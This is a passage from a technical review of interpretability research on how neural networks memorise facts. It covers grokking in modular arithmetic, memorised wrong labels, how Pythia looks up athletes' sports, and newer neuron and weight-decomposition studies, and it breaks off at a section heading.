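The capacity gap may already have closed. After the challenge appeared, one of its two organisers reported that AI agents had found hand-coded solutions that seemed to store as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. The organiser was still checking these solutions, and had meanwhile asked the agents to look for ones whose weights and neuron activity also resemble those of trained networks. This is a sensible next step because very different mechanisms can store the same number of facts.

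Linsefors and Bushnaq store the label for every possible pair of tokens without error, using a network with one more neuron than there are input tokens. The first token switches off every neuron except its own and one that is always on. The second token then sets the first token's neuron to the label's number, and the output layer picks the label closest to that value. This uses the weights very efficiently, but only two neurons are active for any pair, and trained networks look nothing like that.

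Growth at the right rate is even weaker evidence. No method can use fewer than about F log F weights, so any reasonably efficient method needs about that many. Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction with silent neurons nearly matches the growth of trained networks at 90% accuracy, even though trained networks seem to rely on active neurons. Decodability is weak evidence for the same reason. It predicts the size of both trained and constructed MLPs very well, but Dugan and colleagues take this as a sign that it describes efficient fact storage in general rather than any one construction.

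Garcia and colleagues also prove that every MLP of this type is a Hebbian memory once its features are rescaled in a certain way. The proof multiplies the output matrix B by the features' covariance matrix and then by its inverse, which cancel. This works for any B, including a random one that stores nothing useful, as long as there are enough examples for the inverse to exist. The theorem is a convenient way to describe a trained MLP, but it doesn't explain how training arranges the features to keep cross-talk low. Their blog post about the work, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), lists the MLPs of pretrained language models as an open problem.

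The best hand-written construction in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* reached about four-fifths of the trained network's capacity on a table of random bits. The trained solution was spread over nearly all the neurons and resembled a matrix decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table with smaller ones, but the post's author could not figure out exactly how it worked.

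Predictions about a particular trained network would be better evidence. With a correct account of the mechanism, someone should be able to predict from the list of facts which neurons are active for each one, and which facts the network will get wrong first when it has too many to store or its inputs are noisy. For example, if cross-talk is the main cause of failure, errors should be most common among facts with similar keys, and the wrong answers should mostly be the values that belong to those similar keys. It should also be possible to calculate, before changing one fact in the trained weights, how the change would affect the others.

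The hardest test is to recover the list from the weights. When a reader asked whether the aim was to store, remove or find facts, one of the organisers wanted all three but cared most about finding facts in layers that also contain other structure. All the constructions here instead derive the weights from a known list, and an earlier attempt to reverse-engineer fact lookup in a real language model did not succeed.

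## Arithmetic tasks that can be memorised or computed

In Linsefors and Bushnaq's challenge, every pair of symbols has an arbitrary label, so a network can only memorise the labels. If each label is instead the sum of the two symbols, the network can either memorise each label separately or find the rule that generates them all. Researchers have used such tasks to time memorising and rule-finding separately, and to see how a network stores a wrong answer once it has learned the rule.

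### Generalising long after memorising

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of all divisions modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and took about a million steps to get nearly all the other divisions right. The paper calls this delayed generalisation grokking.

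The delay depends on the amount of data. When the training data made up 25% to 30% of one table, each further 1% that Power and colleagues removed added 40% to 50% to the typical time until the network generalised. With much more data, the network learned the training and test examples at almost the same time. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. Although a short formula generates this table, Power and colleagues remark that such data are effectively random to the network.

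Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule inside a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles using standard trigonometric identities, and scores every possible answer c by

cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right sum. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998, which is too close to tell apart reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, these give the right answer a total of 5 and its neighbours about −2.

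This circuit grew gradually. To track it, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how much the loss on the training examples rose. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its examples without using these frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them increasingly, but its loss on new sums stayed high. That loss fell suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

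Multiplication and division can use the same method, because every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable base. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks learn to multiply by adding exponents in this way. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same addition task.

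### What a table costs and what a rule costs

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a network that already gets every training example right still replaces its memorised answers with the rule because the rule is more efficient. A circuit is efficient if it gives correct answers high scores with small weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, while the ordinary loss keeps falling as the scores of correct answers rise. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one, even when both give the same answers.

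The trigonometric circuit stays the same size however many sums are in the training set, but a memorising circuit has to grow with each new one. The answers to 1,500 sums modulo 113 hold about 10,200 bits, and the answers to all 12,769 hold about 87,100. The trigonometric circuit should therefore become the more efficient of the two above some critical dataset size. Grokking also requires it to be slower to learn, or generalisation would not be delayed. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simple simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths could be trained. When both learned at the same speed, the delay disappeared. When the generalising circuit was the less efficient of the two, it never took over.

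To measure how large the weights must be for memorising alone, they trained networks on random labels, where there is no rule to find. The more examples there were, the larger the weights had to be to reach a given score. In networks that had learned the rule, the size needed didn't depend on the number of examples. The size needed varied a lot with the starting weights, and some memorising circuits needed smaller weights than the rule did.

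The theory also led to two previously untested predictions. The first was that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of its data. This happened, and accuracy on the remaining sums dropped sharply around a critical dataset size, regardless of the strength of weight decay. The second was that a network trained on a dataset near that size might end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least six of 200 runs clearly did, and one of them settled at 83% test accuracy.

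This is good evidence that efficiency matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slower. They also assume in their measurements that a network memorises true sums as efficiently as random labels, although true sums have patterns that could make them easier to store.

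### Random labels as a clock

Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures how long networks take to learn a division table. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all divisions modulo a prime, for ten primes from 97 to 139. The generalisation time is the number of epochs until a network gets 99% of the held-out divisions right. To measure the memorisation time, they trained a second network of the same size on an equal number of random labels, which follow no rule and can only be memorised, until it got 99% of them right.

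Memorisation time depended mainly on the share of the network's capacity that the labels take up,

f = bits in the labels / (0.785 × number of parameters),

where 0.785 bits per parameter is the capacity that Song and Ye had measured with random labels. Their fitted formula is

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11f) epochs.

The training set for division modulo 113 has 6,328 examples, whose labels count as about 43,300 bits. For a network with 552,000 parameters, f = 0.1 and the formula gives about 37 epochs. For a network with a fifth as many parameters (110,000), f = 0.5 and the formula gives about 3,100 epochs, which is about 85 times as many.

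The figure for f = 0.5 is probably much too low. Song and Ye stopped training after 5,000 epochs and left the unfinished runs, about a quarter of the 4,400, out of their averages. When they later gave two networks with f = 0.49 more time, these took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, while the formula gives about 2,700. Networks with f = 0.56 and 0.60 still hadn't finished after 30,000. The formula is more accurate when there is more spare capacity. At f = 0.38, it gives about 800 epochs, and two runs averaged 814. Training time also depends on the training settings. At f = 0.036, cutting the learning rate to a tenth raised the average from 17 epochs to about 120.

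According to the formula, training a network of fixed size on more random labels increases the number of presentations needed to learn each one. Arpit and colleagues saw this trend in image classifiers, while Attri and Guth saw the opposite. The exponential is nearly flat when f is small, so some other effect could easily outweigh the predicted increase in a network with plenty of spare capacity.

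### When memorising becomes faster than generalising

Larger networks also generalise in fewer epochs, but generalisation time falls only about in proportion to their size. Memorisation time falls much more steeply at first. A small network can therefore find the rule in less time than it would need to memorise the table, while a larger one memorises the table before it finds the rule. Song and Ye expected grokking to begin at the size where the two times are equal.

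They looked for the smallest network that, in all ten runs, fitted its training set before it generalised. Across the ten primes, the size of this network had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the predicted size. The prediction also worked better than one based on capacity alone, since many networks large enough to store the whole table generalised without delay. But the prediction was consistently too high, and grokking typically first appeared in networks 32% smaller than predicted.

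One possible reason is that a network may fit real arithmetic sooner than it would fit random labels, because a half-learned rule already gets some divisions right. Song and Ye used random inputs that weren't valid equations and didn't test this explanation, but they point out that two datasets with the same number of bits can differ in how hard they are to learn.

The delays near this threshold were also very short. The quickest of the ten runs often generalised only one to five epochs after fitting its training set, whereas Power and colleagues' network took about a thousand times as long to generalise as to memorise. The crossing therefore predicts where a delay first appears but is of little use for predicting its length.

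The evidence for the crossing is also more limited than the correlation suggests. It comes from ten primes, and the generalisation times come from the same runs as the delays they help to predict. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, they could find both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 19 of 42 cases, and the predicted size was typically about 2.7 times too large. Tests with deeper networks and different starting weights were inconclusive. Song and Ye conclude that each training setting needs its own calibration.

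### A limit near p = 168

The number of divisions grows roughly with the square of the prime, so a larger prime makes the table slower to memorise. Song and Ye calculated where memorising would stop being faster at any network size. For this they fitted new formulas, leaving out the networks with the most spare capacity. With P for the number of parameters, these are

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f),

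generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11).

The two curves stop crossing at about p = 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). Above that point, no network of any size should grok consistently.

Experiments with larger primes partly agreed with the formulas. Consistent grokking became rarer, though five sizes still showed it at 173, 181 and 191. None of the sizes tested at 193, 197 or 199 did. Delays still occurred beyond the limit, in eight of ten runs for one size at 197. When Song and Ye trained on a smaller share of the table, consistent grokking returned at 197, as the formulas predict.

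The trend is more believable than the exact limit. Using the earlier memorisation formula instead of the new one in the same calculation moves the limit to about 117, yet consistent grokking occurred at every prime up to 139. The match between the experiments and the limit also depends on requiring a delay in all ten runs, since a single run without one rules out a network size.

Song and Ye's limit concerns which solution a network could reach first, whereas the critical dataset size in Varma and colleagues' theory concerns which one training eventually favours. In both cases, more data favours the rule because a larger table takes more work to store.

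### Wrong answers in their own neurons

A network trained on correct sums can eventually compute the answers with a rule instead of memorising them, but it must still memorise any wrong labels, because no rule produces them. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on half of all additions modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. That left about 1,600 wrong sums to memorise.

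Their main network was an MLP with 500 neurons that square their inputs instead of using a ReLU. Mathematicians can write down weights that carry out the addition rule exactly in such a network. Across the numbers from 0 to 96, each neuron's weights rise and fall like a single cosine wave. Doshi and colleagues could therefore recognise rule neurons by splitting their trained weights into waves of different frequencies, with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and calculating

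(s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …) / (s₁² + s₂² + …)².

Physicists call this the inverse participation ratio. A single wave scores 1, four equally strong waves score 0.25, and an even mixture of all 97 scores about 0.01.

Without regularisation, the network fitted nearly all the wrong labels and still got nearly all new sums right. Its neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons from the lowest score upwards, the network stopped reproducing the wrong labels but stayed accurate on new sums. Deleting from the highest score downwards had the opposite effect. Image networks had shown no such clean division, since the neurons that mattered for a wrong label were scattered over many layers and helped with many pictures.

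With moderate weight decay, the network memorised only some of the wrong labels. With stronger weight decay, it memorised none and gave the true sum for those examples, so its training accuracy settled near 65% while its test accuracy was 100%. Almost all the low-scoring neurons had become rule neurons. Batch normalisation had a similar effect on the answers, but it left the memorising neurons in place and reduced their output. With still stronger weight decay, the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

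Circuit efficiency is a natural explanation. With correct labels, the network can replace memorised answers with the rule without losing training accuracy. With wrong labels, dropping a memorised answer raises the ordinary loss, so the network keeps the answer only if the penalty on the weights it needs is smaller than that increase. A stronger weight penalty therefore favours dropping these answers, even though it made no difference to the accuracy of Varma and colleagues' networks after retraining on less data.

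The separation may be clean partly because of the network's design. The network has only one hidden layer, so all its neurons work directly from the two input numbers and none can use another's result. A memorising neuron can change an answer only by adding to the scores at the output. Doshi and colleagues saw similar shifts in the scores with weight decay in one-layer transformers and three-layer MLPs, but they ran the deletion experiments on the simple network.

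### Correct sums behind memorised errors

Later layers in a deeper network can build on what earlier ones have computed. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the true sum in every digit, as in 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the true sum is 5485. In most of their tests, they looked only at the first digit of the answer.

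The network learned the rule for addition before it memorised the wrong answers. By step 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never received those answers in training. After about step 5,000, it began giving the wrong answers it had been trained on. By the end, it had memorised nearly all of them and still added new numbers correctly. This is the reverse of the order in grokking, and Du and colleagues don't claim that either order is universal.

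The logit lens, a method that applies a network's output layer to the results of earlier layers, showed what the finished network computes before it gives a wrong answer. One layer before the end, this method gave the true first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised one for about 10%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right for about 22% of sums. At the final layer, it almost never gave the true digit and nearly always gave the memorised one. A model with a language model architecture and about 500 million parameters, trained from scratch on the same task, also computed the correct answer first and then replaced it.

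When Du and colleagues gave the network the first digit of the correct answer to a mislabelled sum, it completed the correct answer instead of the wrong one it had memorised.

These results show that both answers are present, but not that the wrong one depends on the rule. To test whether it does, Du and colleagues used a second task with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" An eight-layer network has to work out that the mentor is Drew and then look up Drew's crush. It could memorise a wrong answer without identifying Drew, by attaching the answer directly to the words of the question. They erased the information about the middle person, such as Drew, from the network's internal results by removing the directions from which a simple classifier could read it. The erasure harmed correct answers to new questions most, but it also made the memorised wrong answers much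 less likely, especially when done at layer 2.

They also traced which connections in the network matter for each kind of answer. These circuits overlapped heavily, and the one for correct answers was often contained in the one for memorised errors. This is weaker evidence than the erasure because, in the addition network, the circuit for memorised errors included so many of the connections that it would overlap with almost any other circuit.

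Small changes in how individual neurons respond can replace the correct answer with a memorised one. For 3536 + 4028, the network had memorised 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most normally responds strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, and to some smaller ones. Memorisation lowered its value for this sum from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its overall pattern of responses much the same. When Du and colleagues restored the earlier values in a whole upper layer, the network lost much of its ability to produce the memorised errors and got all the new sums right.

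### Is storing an exception the same as storing noise?

A network trained only on random labels has to distinguish its inputs and attach an answer to each without a rule. Du and colleagues' networks already had a rule that did much of this, and they stored an error partly as a change to the rule's result. So the two kinds of memorisation seem to work differently, at least in networks with several layers.

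Doshi and colleagues' finding of separate neurons doesn't contradict this. Their network could still add after they deleted those neurons, so it too probably computed the true sum and then changed it to the corrupted label. The networks may differ in where this change happens. A network with one hidden layer can only make it at the output, while a deeper network can make it by adjusting neurons that already respond to the sum. The amount of noise may also matter, since Doshi and colleagues corrupted 35% of the labels and Du and colleagues only 5%.

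The network may rely on the rule only in the sense that it uses Drew as one more detail to identify the question, much as it uses the name Adam. Erasing Drew would then damage the stored answer even if the network never calculated the wrong answer from the right one. Removing single attention heads damaged the memorised errors less than the correct answers, which suggests that the network identifies a mislabelled example by many details at once, as a network that stores pure noise could also do.

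A rule may make it easier for the network to find a place for an error, but it hardly reduces the number of bits needed to describe the error. A random answer between 2000 and 9999 holds about 13.0 bits. Knowing the true sum rules out one value for each digit, which leaves 7 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 5,103 possible wrong answers, or 12.3 bits. The network also has to store which sums are exceptions. Measurements of how much random information fits into a network could therefore be useful for exceptions, even if the weights store them differently from random answers.

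In practice, arithmetic tasks differ most clearly from random labels when a memorised answer is damaged. A network trained on random labels has no rule to fall back on, so its output becomes arbitrary. If a network has learned to add but has also memorised some wrong sums, damaging one of those memories tends to produce the correct sum. Researchers can therefore remove the memorised errors and check whether the correct answers return, which they can't do with random labels.

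Du and colleagues compared each network with its own state before it memorised the errors. They did not compare it with a network trained on sums with only random answers, which would show how much of the mechanism is specific to exceptions. If the all-random network also spread its answers over many digits and settled them only in the last layer, those features would belong to memorisation in general, and only the reuse of the true sum would depend on the rule.

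## How Pythia looks up the sport an athlete plays

Researchers could work out how a small transformer adds modulo 113 because addition follows a rule. Most facts about people, such as which sport an athlete plays, don't follow a rule, and a language model stores them among everything else it has learned. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how the language model Pythia looks up such facts. They found which layers do the lookup but not how those layers do it, and they came to suspect that there may be little to understand. Later work with other methods gives some reasons to doubt this suspicion.

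### Cutting 32 layers down to five

The Google DeepMind team studied Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by one example about Tiger Woods and golf. They started with several thousand athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since a model that picks one of three sports at random is right a third of the time.

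The model finds the sport in three stages (the layers are numbered from zero):

1. Attention layers 0 and 1 copy the first name to the position of the surname. The result is roughly the sum of two lists of numbers, one for each name.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a new list of numbers, from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. (An attention head is one of several units in an attention layer that each move information between tokens.)

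In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied factual recall more broadly and found that several independent mechanisms each add to the right answer's score.

The Google DeepMind team checked their three stages by simplifying the model step by step. When they replaced the last stage with a linear classifier calculated from the weights of a single head in layer 16, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. It was still 85% when they removed everything before the athlete's name, replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average, and read the sport after layer 6. For athletes with a one-token first name and a one-token surname, they reduced the whole lookup to five MLP layers that receive the sum of two fixed lists, and this reduced model got 86% of the sports right.

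The five layers have about 50,000 neurons and 260 million weights. Recording which sport each of the 1,500 athletes plays takes at most 2,400 bits, which would fit into about 1,200 weights if each stored two bits. The team was therefore studying a tiny part of whatever these layers store.

### Does one step do everything?

Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the basketball player, so the model has to combine them. One neuron can do this by computing a logical AND. Let M be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let J be 1 if the last name is Jordan and 0 otherwise. If the neuron computes max(M + J − 1, 0), its output is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else.

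A separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, so the Google DeepMind team's single-step detokenisation hypothesis assumed that each neuron responds to many names and that each name activates its own combination of neurons. These neurons would work directly from the athlete's first and last names and output all the model's stored facts about the athlete at once. The team tested this hypothesis in three ways.

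If the neurons work directly from the names, none of the five layers should depend on another's results. The team cut the connections between pairs of layers by replacing what one layer passed to the other with an average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. This counts against the hypothesis but doesn't rule it out, because layer 2 might change every name in the same way, and later layers might depend on that change.

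The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia could state correctly, including his sport, his team, his shirt number and the film he starred in. They replaced the activity of each neuron with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each answer. Each fact depended mostly on different neurons. The neurons' effects were moderately correlated for only two facts, the years in which he joined the NBA and played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

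The most direct test asked whether the neurons compute an AND themselves. If E is a neuron's average activity, the team's measure for Michael Jordan is

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other Michaels) − E(other Jordans) + E(everyone else).

A neuron that adds a separate contribution for each name has an excess of zero. A perfect AND has an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and a neuron that responds to either name has an excess of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The team then compared the excess in each neuron's output with the excess in its input. For example, if the input has an excess of 2 and the output has 2.5, the neuron created a fifth of the total. Among neurons that directly affect which sport the later heads read, the median share created by the neuron was about 23%, so earlier layers must have done most of the combining.

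This test required many subjective choices, and neurons that only strengthen an existing signal would fail it anyway. But all three results count against the simple version of the hypothesis, and the team concluded that it is false.

### Scrambling the names first

Looking up a fact from the sum of two names is hard for the same reason that per-token votes fail on random pairs of symbols. If a neuron's input is positive for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also be positive for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

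According to the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, the first few layers solve this problem by turning each full name into a list of numbers that has little in common with the list for any other name, even one that shares a surname. Computer scientists call such a function a hash. Neurons in later layers can then respond to any set of hashed names, such as those of all baseball players. Hashing requires no information about athletes, and even a layer with random weights does it fairly well, so all the facts would be in the later layers.

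| What the team measured | Prediction of pure hashing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How well a linear classifier reads the sport after each layer | No better than guessing, then a sudden jump | Fairly smooth rise, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
| Size of the MLP output for athletes and for made-up combinations of their names | The same in early layers | Larger for athletes, even in layer 1 |
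| Whether the output is still a sum of separate contributions from the two names | No | Mostly not |

For the last row, let f be the output of an MLP layer. If f only added up contributions from each name, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan).

In most of the five layers, the outputs were 60% to 70% of the way from this equality to having no such structure. Trained layers also broke the equality considerably more than layers with random weights. Hashing would have this effect, but a layer that breaks the equality may be doing something else as well.

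The early layers therefore don't scramble names without regard to who they belong to. The team thinks a weaker version of that idea may be partly true, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also start looking up the sport. They found this version very hard to test because almost any result would fit it.

### The baseball neuron

One neuron in layer 5 was easier to understand. If you pick a baseball player and another athlete at random, this neuron is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. It raises the score for baseball through the head in layer 16 that reads the sport. Fixing the neuron at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284.

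It partly strengthens a signal that earlier layers produced, since its input and output weights point in similar directions. But after the team removed that signal and two related directions from its input, it still ranked a baseball player above another athlete 83% of the time, so it also seems to add some information of its own.

The team also tried to show that the neuron uses details specific to each athlete. They removed from each athlete's list of numbers everything that a combination of the other athletes' lists could reproduce. The neuron still did better than chance, at about 60%. They later realised that noise could explain this, because 1,500 noisy examples aren't enough to estimate a shared "plays baseball" direction exactly, so some of it remains after the removal.

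In news articles, the neuron responded to baseball and sometimes to other sports such as cricket, but in Wikipedia it also responded to the word "External" in "External links".

### Why there may be nothing to read

After these results, the Google DeepMind team asked what an explanation of a lookup could look like. They distinguished microfeatures, which apply to one example or a few very similar ones, from macrofeatures, which apply to many. "Is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature, and "has a vertical edge on the left" for pictures and "first name is George" for athletes are macrofeatures.

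When a network generalises, it uses macrofeatures that help to predict the output, and researchers can hope to find them in its intermediate layers. The team calls a task pure memorisation if the training examples help with a new example only by showing how common each answer is. Such a task has no useful macrofeatures, because a useful one would improve guesses about new examples. The network may still represent useless ones, and Pythia keeps "first name is George" through all five layers.

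Only arbitrary combinations of microfeatures remain. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete. That list describes the neuron exactly, but it is just a lookup table. The network adds up many such tables, and training has found ones whose sum is largest for the right sport. The team argues that a pure lookup can't be broken down further into meaningful steps.

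This follows almost directly from the definition of pure memorisation, so the argument is hard to fault on its own terms. But learning real facts may not be pure memorisation, and a network might be organised in an understandable way even if its intermediate results mean nothing to a person.

### Facts with rules of thumb

The team recognises a middle category, memorisation with rules of thumb. English plurals are an example, since adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. Macrofeatures can help with the regular part of such a task, so it makes sense to look for them there.

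Athletes' sports belong partly in this category, since names offer some clues. A classifier that receives only the last token of the surname predicts the sport better than one with no information. But Pythia does much better than the team thinks such clues would allow, so it must have memorised most of the sports.

Different facts about one person can also predict each other. Someone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball, so a model could save space by storing the team and deriving the sport. But in the test with nine facts, the neurons that mattered for Jordan's sport overlapped little with those that mattered for his league, although one fact nearly implies the other. There is no sign, at least in these five layers, that Pythia saves space by reusing neurons.

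### Order without shared features

Hand-written lookup networks are the clearest evidence that a memorising network can be understandable. Garcia and colleagues can explain what each output weight in their network is for, even when the facts it stores are completely arbitrary.

The Google DeepMind team accepts that a trained network could have some such organisation. For instance, many neurons might each give a weak, independent signal, and the signals would add up to the right answer. The team objects on practical grounds that there are countless possible schemes, and a researcher who disproves one can always move to a similar one that is harder to test. They also doubt that knowing the scheme would be of much use without meaningful intermediate steps.

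Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found such a scheme in trained networks. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations such as birthplace or occupation. Each subject had its own token with a trainable embedding. The embedding came to resemble a sum of the subject's answers, with one term per relation, and the MLP selected the term for the queried relation.

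To confirm this, they froze the MLP, drew a new set of random facts and calculated new subject embeddings from them. The MLP then answered many questions about the new facts correctly without any training on them, which showed that it had learned a general method of selection rather than a table of answers.

The scheme also predicts that a network whose embeddings are too small will confuse answers about the same subject, such as a person's birthplace and occupation. In networks too small to store all 16 relations, 78% to 84% of errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. None of the hand-written constructions has yielded a comparable prediction about a trained network's errors.

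But this only partly answers the question the Google DeepMind team left open. In the transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, the arbitrary facts are in the embeddings, which are a table with one row per subject. Pythia has no row for Michael Jordan, so it has to compute one from the two tokens of his name. The Google DeepMind team couldn't explain that step, and Ravfogel and colleagues explain only what a model can do after it.

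The evidence from real language models is weaker. In five of them, a linear classifier could often extract facts about people, companies and films from the model's activations for the name. It was most accurate 50% to 80% of the way through the layers. This shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the models use it the way the small transformers do.

### Treating the lookup as a black box

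Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers take the output of the early MLP layers as given, without trying to explain how the layers compute it. Researchers already treat a model's first step this way, when it looks up each token's embedding in a table. The team suggests thinking of the early MLP layers as a similar table, with embeddings for names that span several tokens. Researchers can then study what these embeddings represent and how later layers use them.

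This is reasonable only if the early layers do little else with a name. The sport was still readable when Pythia received only the name, which supports this. The team also ran ordinary text through the model with all but the last few tokens removed. The results in the early layers were very similar to those from the full text, and the similarity fell gradually over the first ten layers.

The team took their failure as evidence against trying to reverse-engineer everything in a language model. The failure did not make them much more pessimistic about interpretability research as a whole, because they expect most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in later layers.

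Lawrence Chan, who had worked with Nanda on the circuit for modular addition, responded with a harder case. Some documents contain canary strings, which are random strings that people insert to check later whether a model was trained on the document. Models can often recite these strings, even though a random string has no macrofeatures. Chan saw this kind of memorisation as a large part of the reason for pessimism about full reverse-engineering. Chan hoped that no important reasoning depends on it in a way that researchers need to understand. They might not be able to list every fact behind a dangerous ability, but they could recognise the circuits that use those facts.

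Chan also noticed that the team hadn't described the experiments behind one of their claims. They had written that small networks trained to give random labels to pairs of integers were no easier to interpret than Pythia. The team told Chan privately that they had run several such experiments and left them out because the results were all negative. These experiments would test the argument better than athletes' sports do, because no rule of thumb can predict random labels. But without a description of what the team tried, the negative results are weak evidence that nothing can be found. Linsefors and Bushnaq's challenge is about nearly the same task.

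In a review about a year later, Nanda still thought the idea was good and the results "fairly negative". Nanda trusted the analysis of the three stages more than most other studies of factual recall, but had seen little work build on it. The project had led Nanda to pursue other approaches, such as transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a larger network whose parts are easier to interpret.

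### Newer attempts on real models

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report something closer to one neuron per name. They searched the language model Qwen2.5-7B for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each of 200 well-known people, places and other subjects. For 99% of them, this neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

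They then reversed the neuron's effect and amplified it up to threefold. Doing this to Barack Obama's neuron cut the model's recall about him to 12% of its normal level on their measure, but hardly changed its recall about Donald Trump. The effect was clear and specific for 131 of the 200 subjects. In another test, they replaced the name in a question with "X" and switched on the subject's neuron. The right answer was then among the model's top five guesses for 63% of questions, compared with 2% when they switched on another subject's neuron.

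This seems to contradict the finding that different facts about Michael Jordan depend on different neurons. But the experiments used different models, and the effect was weaker in the other model families that Yona and colleagues tried. The Google DeepMind team also tested only layers 2 to 6, while many of the neurons in Qwen were in layer 1. Reversing a neuron is also a much harsher intervention than setting it to its average. If both findings are right, an early neuron may identify the person, and different neurons may then supply each fact. "Is Barack Obama" is a microfeature, so finding a neuron for it doesn't conflict with the argument about pure memorisation, though it does show that a lookup can have a readable intermediate step.

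The neurons aren't perfectly specific. One ranked highest for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy.

Parameter decomposition looks for structure in a model's weights by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of outer products, the same simple pieces that an associative memory uses to store facts. It tries to make the model need as few of these pieces as possible for any one input. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied it to the smallest GPT-2 with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. In the first MLP layer, they found two pieces that were active only on Bryant's name and one that was active only on Woods's. Removing a person's pieces from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the right sport and had little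 effect on other facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so they had removed the link in only one direction.

Unlike many attempts to edit facts, this removes something already in the weights. Nanda has warned that an edit which adds new weights may just override the old fact without showing where it was stored. But the method had only two sentences to explain, so it could easily give each its own pieces. With 1,500 athletes, the pieces might be used for arbitrary groups of names, which would make them no easier to interpret than the neurons.

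In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun, Linsefors and colleagues (2026) have since decomposed a whole small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They use a stricter test, in which the model must keep working even when an adversary chooses which supposedly unneeded pieces to remove. They also draw attribution graphs, which trace how the pieces influence each other and the output, and they used what they learned to change how the model predicts emoticons. In their announcement of the paper, they call the approach more or less ready for larger models. A network trained on random pairs would be a good test of whether the approach can explain lookup, because researchers could compare the pieces it finds with the full list of stored labels.

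## From mislabelled images to memorised text

A method that finds random labels in an image classifier would be more useful for AI safety if it also found memorised material in a language model. In 2025, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, edited the weights of both kinds of network in the same way, which removed most of the memorised labels and most of the memorised text. The edit also damaged the language model's arithmetic and recall of facts. Losing facts is a drawback because much of what networks memorise from natural data, unlike random labels, is worth keeping.

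### Why natural data reward memorisation

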